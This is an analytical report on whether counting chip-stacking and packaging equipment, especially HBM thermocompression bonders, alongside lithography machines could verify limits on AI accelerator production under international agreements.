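# Tracking chip-stacking and packaging equipment to verify AI hardware production

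## How an AI accelerator is stacked and packaged

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Data centres buy it as a package of several pieces of silicon on a shared base, where some pieces compute and others hold data. If a state promised to limit the number of accelerators it makes, sales of packaging machines might show whether it kept the promise.

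Researchers have proposed this kind of tracking for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Packaging machines, which are used after the circuits are printed, are worth considering because packaging has also become a limit on output. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) attributes much of the constraint on stacked memory to packaging, which involves ultra-thin dies and very fine connections. How much we could learn from counting these machines depends on what each one does and who runs it. Both are easiest to see by following one accelerator from finished wafers to finished package.

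### Why the memory sits beside the processor

According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), AI accelerators often sit idle waiting for data. Computer scientists have called this problem the memory wall since the 1990s. The remedy is to increase bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. Ordinary working memory (DRAM) sits in separate chips elsewhere on the circuit board and connects to the processor through fairly few wires.

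High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of memory circuit as other DRAM, but its dies are stacked. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, with one circuit on it. The stack includes a base die at the bottom that handles traffic in and out, and it sits right next to the processor. The short distance leaves room for thousands of very fine wires. A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data lines and delivers up to two terabytes a second, double the figure for HBM3, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). The gain over memory outside the package is about tenfold, according to Patooghy (2025) in *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*.

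NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator, in full production in 2026, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and can read it at 19.2 terabytes a second. The memory is in eight stacks with 2,048 lines each, so each line carries about 9.4 billion bits a second. At this rate, the processor can read its entire memory about 67 times a second. A language model that filled the memory and needed all of it to produce each token (a word or part of a word) could generate at most 67 tokens a second in a single conversation. With a tenth of the bandwidth, it could generate six or seven. Real systems serve many users at once and often read only part of the model for each token, but NVIDIA's engineers still treat memory, more than arithmetic, as the main limit on the speed of text generation.

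Putting memory and processor on one piece of silicon would bring them even closer, but they need different manufacturing processes. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, explains that DRAM holds each bit as a charge in a deep, narrow capacitor and that the memory array tolerates little heat, so process steps from processor plants do not transfer easily. *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025) explains that adding even modest processing circuits to a memory chip raises manufacturing costs, and that the chip has little area to spare and cannot easily shed the extra heat. The industry therefore makes HBM in memory plants and joins it to the processor at the end.

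### From memory wafer to tested stack

The memory maker works on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold hundreds of dies. An etching tool bores narrow holes into the silicon. Zakaria gives their size as 3 to 5 micrometres across and less than 100 deep. Deposition tools line each hole with insulation and fill it with copper to form a through-silicon via (TSV), a vertical metal connection through the die. According to *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026), TSVs allow connections across the whole face of a die, while dies placed side by side can connect only along their edges. SK hynix told the Hot Chips conference that an HBM4 part has more than 20,000 TSVs, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

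The plant then adds metal wiring and micro-bumps, tiny beads of solder that will connect each die to its neighbour. A grinder removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the buried ends of the vias are close to the surface. The dies must be thin because the finished HBM4 stack is 775 micrometres high and holds twelve memory dies and a base die, which leaves less than 60 micrometres for each layer, including the joint. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily, so plants fix the wafer to a rigid temporary carrier while they work on it. A dicing tool then cuts the wafer into dies with a blade, a laser or plasma.

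Makers then stack the dies, using different methods. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonders, which use heat and pressure to attach each die to the one below through a film that fills the gap. SK hynix melts the solder of a whole stack at once and then injects a liquid that hardens between the dies, a method it calls mass reflow-molded underfill. A newer version adds a step beforehand to hold the dies in place, because thin dies warp. Two makers can therefore produce the same number of stacks with rather different tools. SK hynix expects to need hybrid bonders, which join copper to copper without solder, for stacks of twenty dies or more.

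Memory makers used to produce the base die in their own DRAM process. For HBM4, SK hynix and Samsung have moved to a logic process, the kind used to make processors, and the industry has turned to the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC for such dies. Micron kept a DRAM process for its HBM4 base die, but Zakaria reports that it will go to TSMC for the next version.

Every step spoils some units, and yield is the share that still work afterwards. In stacking, the losses compound. If each added die had a hypothetical 99 percent chance of working, a stack of twelve would work 89 percent of the time, and a package with eight such stacks only 38 percent. Manufacturers reduce these losses by testing parts before joining them. SK hynix tests every finished stack so that bad ones aren't mounted on an expensive interposer.

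### From stack to package

The processor comes from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Rubin has two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. These dies and the memory stacks sit side by side on the interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them.

TSMC's family of processes for this is called CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC's *CoWoS®* describes three forms. CoWoS-S has a solid silicon interposer of up to about 2,700 square millimetres, with its own TSVs. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with polymer and copper wiring. CoWoS-L, which suits larger packages, embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded layer, so that the densest wiring is only where dies connect to each other.

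The order of work, for the silicon version, follows the name. WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* sets it out:

1. A bonder attaches the dies, through micro-bumps, to interposers that are still part of a wafer. Underfill, a resin, then flows into the gaps and hardens.
2. A grinder thins the back of the interposer wafer until its vias appear.
3. Further tools form larger solder bumps on that side, and a dicing tool cuts the wafer into separate assemblies.
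4. Each assembly goes onto a substrate, a multilayer board that spreads the interposer's crowded contacts out to the wider spacing of an ordinary circuit board.

The insulation between the substrate's layers is usually Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. According to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*, the next steps are encapsulation, testing and adding the parts that carry away heat.

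SK hynix said at Hot Chips that memory, which used to be attached last, is now attached first in AI packages, so the stacks must withstand the heat and mechanical stress of every later step. A fault late in assembly can ruin the processor and eight good memory stacks.

Few of these tools are used only in packaging. Pereira and Saroha, in *Why the takeover interest in BESI reflects a broader transformation*, list lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement among the processes that packaging lines now share with chip plants. A customer may buy an etching tool for TSVs or for something else, so a sale is hard to interpret. Sales of thermocompression bonders are more informative because demand for them comes largely from HBM.

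### How many dies one accelerator contains

Each of Rubin's eight stacks holds twelve memory dies. NVIDIA's specification lists twelve chips in the package, counting each stack as one, which leaves four on the processor side, including the two compute dies. AMD's MI455X, another 2026 accelerator, uses CoWoS-L to join twelve stacks to eight compute dies, two cache dies and two input/output dies. Its stacks are also twelve dies high, with 3 gigabytes per die, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*.

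| | NVIDIA Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| HBM4 stacks | 8 | 12 |
| DRAM dies (12 per stack) | 96 | 144 |
| Base dies (1 per stack) | 8 | 12 |
| Processor-side dies | 4 | 12 |
| All dies, leaving out the interposer | 108 | 168 |

Most of the joining happens in the memory plant, because one Rubin requires 96 placements of a memory die onto a stack and only about a dozen placements onto the interposer. The Korean news article *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported in December that NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. At 72 Rubins a rack, 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks, or nearly seven million DRAM dies to thin, cut and stack every month.

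The number of dies per accelerator is a design choice that can change quickly. NVIDIA is reportedly moving Rubin Ultra, a later model, from stacks of twelve memory dies to stacks of eight because memory has become expensive, according to Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. If the number of stacks stays the same, this cuts die placements by a third, so the same bonders at the same speed could supply 50% more accelerators, each with less memory. Bonders are also used for compute dies. AMD joins the MI455X's compute dies by hybrid bonding, so a current accelerator already depends on hybrid bonders before any memory maker adopts them for taller stacks.

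### Who performs each step

Three memory makers, SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, produce nearly all HBM. They make the DRAM wafers, form the TSVs, thin and cut the wafers, and stack and test the dies. TSMC makes the processor dies for the MI455X, a rival to Rubin, and for many other accelerators. It also runs the CoWoS lines. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes Japan as a leading source of wafers, chemicals, substrates and manufacturing equipment.

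Contract assembly and test firms, which package chips made by other companies, do some of this work. ASE, SPIL and Amkor have long mounted interposers on substrates under licence from TSMC, while TSMC kept most of the chip-on-wafer step for itself. *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (TrendForce, 2026), which relies on Korean and Taiwanese press reports, says that TSMC has decided to outsource much more chip-on-wafer work and that the contractors have ordered new production lines. ASE and SPIL have also set aside money for their own chip-on-wafer lines, backed by customers such as AMD. Under that plan, TSMC would ship finished processor wafers straight to the contractor, which would do all the packaging. Anyone counting the tools would have to visit more companies and sites than a year or two ago.

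Memory makers sell HBM as a separate product, so stacking and packaging can take place in different countries, or even in different years. For example, AI Frontiers reports that Huawei's accelerators have relied mainly on HBM stacks that the company stockpiled from Samsung, with a smaller share from SK hynix. The bonders that made those stacks were in its Korean suppliers' plants, so a count of bonders in China would have missed them.

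## Lithography machines as the standard of comparison

Researchers who want to track chipmaking equipment usually begin with lithography machines, which pattern a chip one layer at a time. The wavelength of their light limits how fine the pattern can be. The newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, are unusually easy to count. Older machines also come mostly from one supplier, but it is much harder to draw conclusions from their number.

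### Why EUV machines are the usual candidate

ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the world's EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes how one works. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second, producing light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Nearly every material absorbs this light, so the machine steers it to the wafer with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. One machine contains more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million.

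ASML sells few extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that ASML sold 418 lithography systems of all kinds in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute classes 374 of these as older, deep ultraviolet machines, which leaves 44 EUV machines. A worldwide register of EUV machines would have gained fewer than one entry a week that year.

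A rival would have to reproduce ASML's suppliers as well as its designs. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and said in its 2024 annual report that it could not stay in business if that supply were interrupted for a long time.

The Dutch government has barred exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that people ridiculed a 2026 rumour that China had obtained one anyway. A smuggler would need to move a very large machine unnoticed, and the buyer would then have to run it without the ASML engineers who normally keep it working.

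### What existing records show

No international body keeps a register of lithography machines. ASML publishes its sales revenue by country. Rochefort (2026), in *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 % malgré la pression*, reported in October that the company's sales in China had more than doubled in one quarter. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its annual sales, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. An outsider cannot tell from these figures how many machines arrived, which models they were or which plants received them. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of machines. In 2024 China took 59 percent of ASML's lithography systems but provided only 36 percent of its sales revenue, because China cannot buy EUV machines, which cost much more.

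Governments that license exports hold better records, because licence applications name the buyer. The House committee obtained some of this data. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker asked the US Commerce Department for 196 licences to ship to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, or to a restricted affiliate. Officials approved 110 and denied 22. The other 64 had been returned or were still pending. The committee's data did not show which items the licences covered. Most of ASML's shipments to China leave from the Netherlands and need no US licence, so they do not appear in these records.

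The committee also asked the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) for their sales figures. The result is the closest thing to a register that anyone has published. The companies supplied data for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025, along with their main customers in China. The committee calculated from these data that the share of ASML's immersion machines, the most capable type below EUV, going to China rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. The survey has weaknesses as a model for verification, because the committee accepted the companies' figures as accurate, the companies' financial years do not line up, and nobody is obliged to repeat the exercise.

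Sales figures also cover only new machines. To estimate what a country can make, an analyst needs the installed base, meaning all the tools of one kind now in place. The public has to rely on estimates of how many advanced lithography machines China has. *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous commentary on the industry (@lithos_graphein, 2026), puts the number in operation at 350, and the American Enterprise Institute writes of several hundred.

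### What the treaty proposals would add

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how states such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They argue that the supply chain is so narrow that tracking critical items such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. They suggest that key production facilities register with a central verifier, and that intelligence agencies and an international body also track major parts of the supply chain, from raw materials to EUV machines. They rate the feasibility of this wider tracking as medium and expect it to take one to three years to set up. They doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking,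 and they warn that highly capable AI systems might help a state find other ways to make chips.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give similar ratings in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They consider states technically ready to watch for the construction of new chip plants, but think equipment controls and inspections inside plants would still take significant effort to implement.

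The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its technical body would track each new AI chip from manufacture to a declared data centre, monitoring the production of HBM and processor dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. The drafters single out EUV machines as a good place to start monitoring the inputs to production.

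The draft treats equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally expect approval to sell each other AI chips, but selling the equipment that makes them would require unanimous approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would assess whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip has a working life of only a few years, while a plant can produce new ones for many. A state could join, build up its production and then withdraw. The council could also cap annual output to slow such a breakout.

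Monitoring factories this way has some precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to police, because a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do.

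The draft does not say how it would treat most packaging tools. It puts packaging plants under monitoring, but the only production machine it names is the EUV machine, and its definitions are left to an annex that has yet to be written. It would also let members freely trade equipment used to make other advanced chips. Whoever writes the annex will have to decide whether that freedom covers tools that can be used for both AI chips and other advanced chips.

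Other researchers give equipment less attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment and three include inspections of chip plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six verification layers, or sources of evidence about compliance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Equipment tracking is not among them. It would mainly help with one part of the problem, establishing that nobody has a hidden stock of chips.

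Koopmanschap and Barten expect equipment to become more important over time. Many agreements would set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. As better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs, the threshold has to fall too. At present, a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide. If a violation needed less computing power, a smaller and simpler plant would be enough, and controls that depend on knowing about every plant would weaken. Tracking the machines as well as the chips would strengthen those controls.

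Their own analysis weakens this argument, because they expect hidden data centres to escape detection well before hidden chip plants do. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator, draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can detect. One with the computing power of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Equipment tracking cannot find chips that a state hid before the agreement began, but it could help ensure that the state adds no new ones.

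### Immersion machines in China

Governments have already tried, with poor results, to separate deep ultraviolet lithography machines for advanced chips from those for ordinary ones. These machines use 193-nanometre light and ordinary lenses. In an immersion machine, a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer allows finer detail. ASML ships about 90 percent of immersion machines.

A single exposure on an immersion machine cannot match EUV, but a chipmaker can get closer by multi-patterning, which spreads the pattern of one layer over two, three or four exposures. SMIC made and sold 7-nanometre chips this way in 2022, without any EUV machines. (The figure names a generation of manufacturing process, and lower numbers are more advanced.) The method is expensive, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been willing to pay for it. The American Enterprise Institute reports estimates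 that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent.

In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three best immersion models. The United States required licences for an older model, the NXT:1980i, but only for shipments to certain advanced plants. That model is useful for 28-nanometre chips, which count as mature technology, but it can also produce 7-nanometre ones. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for plants making mature chips. Over the same period, orders for two of the newly restricted models fell to zero.

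Public records do not show which machines in China print advanced chips. Analysts know that some immersion machines print them, because SMIC sells advanced chips and has no EUV machines. They could not have learned this from a list of machine locations.

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe how a restricted plant could use machines in a neighbouring plant. An automated overhead track can carry wafers between two adjacent SMIC plants. One makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. The other officially makes only mature chips and could import many tools that its neighbour could not. A wafer could travel to the unrestricted plant, go through a machine there and return. A location tracker on the machine would not detect this, because the machine would not have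 moved. Patel and colleagues infer this sharing from the layout and do not document particular wafers making the trip. They conclude that regulators should assume they cannot control how equipment is used once it is in China.

The House committee has recommended location trackers for suitable tools. It would also require toolmakers to inspect plants regularly and confirm that their machines serve only permitted production. Inspections could reveal more than trackers about what a machine is used to produce, but only if inspectors can see which wafers it has processed and what happened to them afterwards. Restricting software is another possible control. In December 2024 the US government restricted programs that adapt deep ultraviolet machines for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own.

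A rough calculation shows that the number of machines is a poor guide to AI output. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024. Each could in theory make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, or about 216 million in total. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and repeating the dozen most critical ones brings the total to roughly 100 passes. Running nonstop, the 90 machines could make all the passes for about 2.2 million wafers a year, and could process more wafers if older machines handled the less demanding layers.

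Huawei's reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million processor dies. Suppose each wafer yielded only 20 working dies. Huawei would then need 80,000 wafers, less than 4 percent of what the lithography machines purchased in a single year could process. Machines stop for repairs and print many other kinds of chip, but even after a large correction for both, capacity would far exceed what the target required. An inspector who knew the exact number of machines could not tell from it whether China was making 100,000 accelerators or several million.

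The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit production more tightly than lithography does. The House committee cites an analysis that put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 Ascend 910C accelerators, with the help of stockpiled HBM, and projected a fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if HBM remained scarce. The US government's estimate for 2025 was much lower, at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips. If memory is the scarcer input, counting the tools that stack it could give a closer estimate of accelerator output than counting lithography machines.

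### Five tests for a tool

The two kinds of lithography machine suggest five questions to ask about any packaging tool:

1. Is the tool necessary? If a plant can make accelerators without it, finding none proves little.
2. How much of its use serves AI chips? If the share is small or unknown, a count gives only an upper limit on output.
3. How few firms supply it? When there are only one or two, their sales records cover almost every machine.
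4. Can anyone follow it after sale? An inspector needs to know where the tool is and also what it is doing.
5. What is its replacement time? This is the time a state cut off from the supplier needs to obtain a working substitute in useful numbers. Once it has one, the supplier's records no longer cover all of its production.

| Test | EUV machines | Immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | For the most advanced processors; not for 7 nm accelerators | Yes, for 7 nm production without EUV |
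| Use for AI chips | Partial; phone processors use some of the same processes | Unknown, probably small |
| Suppliers | ASML only | ASML ships about 90% |
| Followed after sale | Location: yes. Use: only with access to the plant | Location: possible. Use: only with close inspection |
| Replacement time | Long; China's official target was 2030 | Shorter; a Chinese prototype was in testing by 2025 |

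EUV machines meet the criteria of supply and location well, but necessity less well. China had none when SMIC began to sell 7-nanometre chips, so an accurate count of zero would not have ruled out production of AI accelerators. The count was still informative about cost and quality, because SMIC had to accept more processing steps and lower yields without EUV. Counting EUV machines could be useful for verifying a treaty that limited only the most advanced accelerators, but a treaty that limited all AI accelerators would have to cover immersion machines as well.

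Replacement times are the least certain entries. A Chinese industrial plan from 2015 called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The House committee found that China had missed the first target and had no commercially viable machine of either kind, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype deep ultraviolet machine from a Chinese firm. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief said that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to tighten controls on such equipment, would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in continuing its sales, but a ban could also weaken verification, because it gives the buyer a reason to stop depending on suppliers whose records are most useful while that dependence lasts.

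## Thermocompression bonders and memory-stacking capacity

All three large makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack their dies with thermocompression (TC) bonders, and a few companies supply nearly all of these machines. The largest supplier, Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea, has to publish its biggest orders, so anyone can already roughly count some of the world's memory-stacking equipment without a treaty.

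### One bonding cycle

Memory dies reach the bonder already thinned and cut, on a sheet of sticky tape. The machine builds the stacks on a wafer of base dies. For each memory die, it goes through the same steps:

1. **Pick up.** A part below the tape pushes the die upwards while a suction head lifts it off.
2. **Align.** Cameras find marks on the die and on the stack, and the machine adjusts the head until the bumps sit over their pads.
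3. **Heat and press.** The head lowers the die onto the stack and heats the solder past its melting point, about 220°C for a common tin-silver alloy.
4. **Cool.** The head holds the die still until the solder hardens, because a thin die can shift or bend if the head lets go too early.

The head then returns for the next die. The Asia Business Daily's *Supplied to SK Hynix HBM Lines* describes 8 to 12 repetitions per stack.

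Oxide on the metal prevents a good joint, so some processes remove it with a chemical called flux, which has to be even. Hanmi and a newer Korean rival, Hanwha Semitech, are in a legal dispute partly about how a bonder levels and checks the flux. Hanwha argues that Hanmi's white inspection light contains the blue wavelengths covered by a Hanwha patent, according to 권 (2026), in *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기*. The companies agreed to mediation in autumn 2026.

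Hanmi's lawsuit concerns the layout of the machine, including a design with two modules and four bonding heads. Some of the bonders that ASMPT, a Singapore-based toolmaker, sells to SK hynix have two heads, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). Two machines that each count as one bonder in a register could therefore differ by a factor of two in how many dies they handle at once, so a useful register would also record the number of heads on each machine.

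### How the two stacking processes use the bonder

Samsung and Micron bond memory dies using a non-conductive film. They apply the film to the wafer before cutting it, so each die has its own layer. Under the heated bonding head, the film softens and flows around the bumps while the solder melts, then hardens and fills the gap. The head has to press hard enough to squeeze the film out from between each bump and its pad. The head repeats this process for each die, so heating and cooling take up much of the machine's time. *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) cites a Korean press report that this more complex process makes the equipment more expensive.

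In SK hynix's process, mass reflow with moulded underfill, an oven does most of the heating and a moulding tool fills the gaps, so each die needs less time under the bonding head. The newer version adds a step to hold thin dies in place, which offsets part of the time saved.

Suppose, for illustration, that a bonding head spends 15 seconds on each die in the film process and 5 seconds in mass reflow. Fifty identical machines could then place three times as many dies in an SK hynix plant, which uses mass reflow, as in a Micron plant, which uses film. The mass-reflow plant would also need enough ovens and moulding tools to keep up, and a count of bonders would not reveal a shortage of either. Hanmi makes bonders for both processes, so an inspector would need to know the model and the customer before estimating how many stacks a given number of Hanmi machines could produce.

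### Who makes the bonders

The best public figures on market share come from the research firm TechInsights, as announced by Hanmi. *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that Hanmi earned $247.7 million from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, or 71.2 percent of the market. This implies a total market of about $348 million, of which the other suppliers together earned about $100 million.

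| Supplier | Share of revenue | Implied revenue | Reported HBM customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi (South Korea) | 71.2% | $248 million | SK hynix, Micron |
| SEMES (South Korea) | 13.1% | $46 million | Samsung, its parent |
| ASMPT (Singapore) | 5.6% | $19 million | SK hynix |
| Yamaha Robotics (Japan) | 5.6% | $19 million | Samsung |
| All others | 4.5% | $16 million | Include SK hynix and Samsung |

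Korean news reports often give a price of about 3 billion won (roughly $2 million) for a Hanmi bonder. At that price, $348 million would buy about 170 machines. A world register of HBM bonders would have gained a still manageable four or five entries a week, compared with fewer than one a week for EUV lithography machines in 2024.

Pereira and Saroha, analysts at the research firm Yole Group, give a much larger figure of more than $750 million for sales of TC bonding equipment in 2025. Their figure covers the whole year and every use of the technology, including processors built from several dies and optical components mounted beside a chip. If HBM bonders had sold at the same rate in the last quarter as in the first three, their sales for the year would have been about $464 million, or roughly 60 percent of Yole's figure. The two firms may define the market differently, so the percentage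 is only a rough guide. But counting all TC bonders as HBM bonders could overestimate memory-stacking capacity by more than half.

Revenue share is also a poor guide to which machines are in use. ASMPT had only 5.6 percent of HBM bonder revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Yet in December 2025 TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reported that SK hynix was using about fifty bonders for HBM4, roughly half of them from ASMPT. ASMPT had won an order for dozens of machines in October 2024, and any it delivered that year would not count toward 2025 revenue.

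Hanwha's figures are harder to reconcile with the TechInsights shares. *한화세미텍, 김진우 신임 대표 내정... 반도체 장비 확장 가속* (고, 2026) reports that the company's HBM bonder sales passed 90 billion won in 2025. The TechInsights shares leave only about 23 billion won through September for all suppliers outside the top four, including Hanwha. Both can be right if Hanwha recorded about three quarters of its annual sales in the last three months. That seems odd, because Hanwha had already received 80.5 billion won of orders by May and was due to deliver one contract, worth 21 billion won, by July. TechInsights may have classified some machines differently, or Hanwha may have had to wait for SK hynix to accept its machines before recording the sales. A verifier could quickly settle the question with delivery records, which outsiders don't have.

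### From slump to expected shortage

Bonder sales rise and fall much more sharply than memory production. *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* (Hong, 2026) reports that Hanmi's revenue for January to March 2026 was 65.5 percent lower than a year earlier, and that observers blamed delayed orders as customers moved to HBM4. Memory makers didn't cut HBM output by two thirds that quarter. They kept using the machines they already had, and Samsung began shipping mass-produced HBM4 in February.

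Orders later recovered. Hanwha's sales of chipmaking equipment in the third quarter of 2026 were 115.2 percent higher than a year earlier. In July, Hanmi warned that demand for its bonders could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*). The warning deserves some caution because a toolmaker gains when customers fear a shortage and order early.

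Hanmi's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In 2024 the company could make 264 bonders a year and planned to raise this to 420 in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge... Hanmi Semiconductor Targets 1.2 Trillion KRW Sales*. Its sales target for 2025 was 1.2 trillion won, but its revenue that year from all products was 576.7 billion won, as Digital Today (2026) reported. At 3 billion won a machine, Hanmi's HBM bonder revenue for the first nine months of 2025 equals only about 120 machines. If Hanmi built the factory space it had planned, much of it must have stood idle.

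Counting bonders would be more useful during a real shortage of them. Every machine would then run around the clock, so the number of stacks produced would rise and fall with the number of machines, provided that nothing else limited production. When memory makers have spare bonders, the count gives only an upper limit on output.

### Counting one order

On 8 June 2026 Hanmi disclosed that SK hynix had ordered 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million) of its TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin machines for HBM4. Reports of the filing give the buyer, the model, the value and the delivery deadline, but only estimates of the number of machines. The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026) gives a typical price of around 3 billion won:

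44.2 billion won ÷ 3 billion won per machine ≈ 14.7 machines

Industry watchers therefore estimate that the order covers 14 or 15 machines. The weak point is the assumed price of 3 billion won per machine, a round number that observers also used for an order in May 2025. The 2026 machine is an upgraded model and may cost more. If it cost 4 billion won, the price reported for ASMPT's two-head machine, the order would cover 11. A range of 11 to 15 is reasonable and narrow enough to be useful.

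The same method gives a rough total for the machines SK hynix has ordered from Hanmi. The Asia Business Daily lists orders of 101.2 billion won in the second half of 2023, then 86 billion and 21.5 billion in early 2024. Evertiq's *SK Hynix places $109m order with Hanmi Semiconductor* reports another, worth about 150 billion won at the exchange rate of the time. *한미반도체, 442억 SK하이닉스 HBM4 본딩 장비 수주* (권, 2026) puts SK hynix's 2025 orders at 55.2 billion won. These orders total about 414 billion won, or about 140 machines at 3 billion won each. Wang reports that Hanmi raised its prices for SK hynix by 25 to 28 percent in 2025. If the earlier machines were cheaper by that proportion, the total is closer to 170.

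By the end of 2025, SK hynix had probably ordered between 140 and 170 Hanmi bonders in two and a half years. Only about 25 of the fifty bonders then working on HBM4 could have been Hanmi's, since ASMPT had supplied about half and Hanwha's were not in use. The rest of Hanmi's machines were presumably making older kinds of HBM, waiting for conversion or standing idle. The order records give a fair estimate of how many machines SK hynix had bought, but they don't show how many were available for the newest accelerators.

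The June order also shows how quickly capacity can grow, since the delivery deadline was 2 September, less than three months after the announcement. If states declared their equipment only once a year, a memory maker could order, install and start using new bonders between declarations. News reports differ on where the machines were going. The Korea Times names SK hynix's new M15X plant in Cheongju, while 권 reports that they were bound for a packaging plant in the same city.

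Press forecasts cannot replace these records. In December 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that SK hynix would probably order about 100 bonders in March 2026 from its three suppliers. SK hynix's June order from Hanmi covered about 15. SK hynix may have bought others from ASMPT or Hanwha, or postponed them.

### Orders that never appear

A company on South Korea's main stock exchange must disclose any supply contract worth at least 5 percent of its previous year's sales. For Hanmi in 2026, that threshold is about 28.8 billion won (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*). At 3 billion won a machine, Hanmi could sell nine bonders in one contract without disclosing it. That is almost a fifth of the number SK hynix was using for HBM4 at the end of 2025. If Hanmi's 2026 sales reach the 785 billion won that one brokerage forecasts, the threshold will rise enough that it could sell thirteen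 bonders per contract in 2027 without disclosure.

This gap already matters. 이 reports that Hanmi has begun supplying bonders for AI processor packages to a Taiwanese foundry, and that the foundry's name and the contract's value are secret. The order is for at least ten machines, and its reported estimated value is just under the disclosure threshold. Nothing suggests that the parties chose the size to avoid disclosure, but a state trying to hide purchases could easily split them into contracts of that size.

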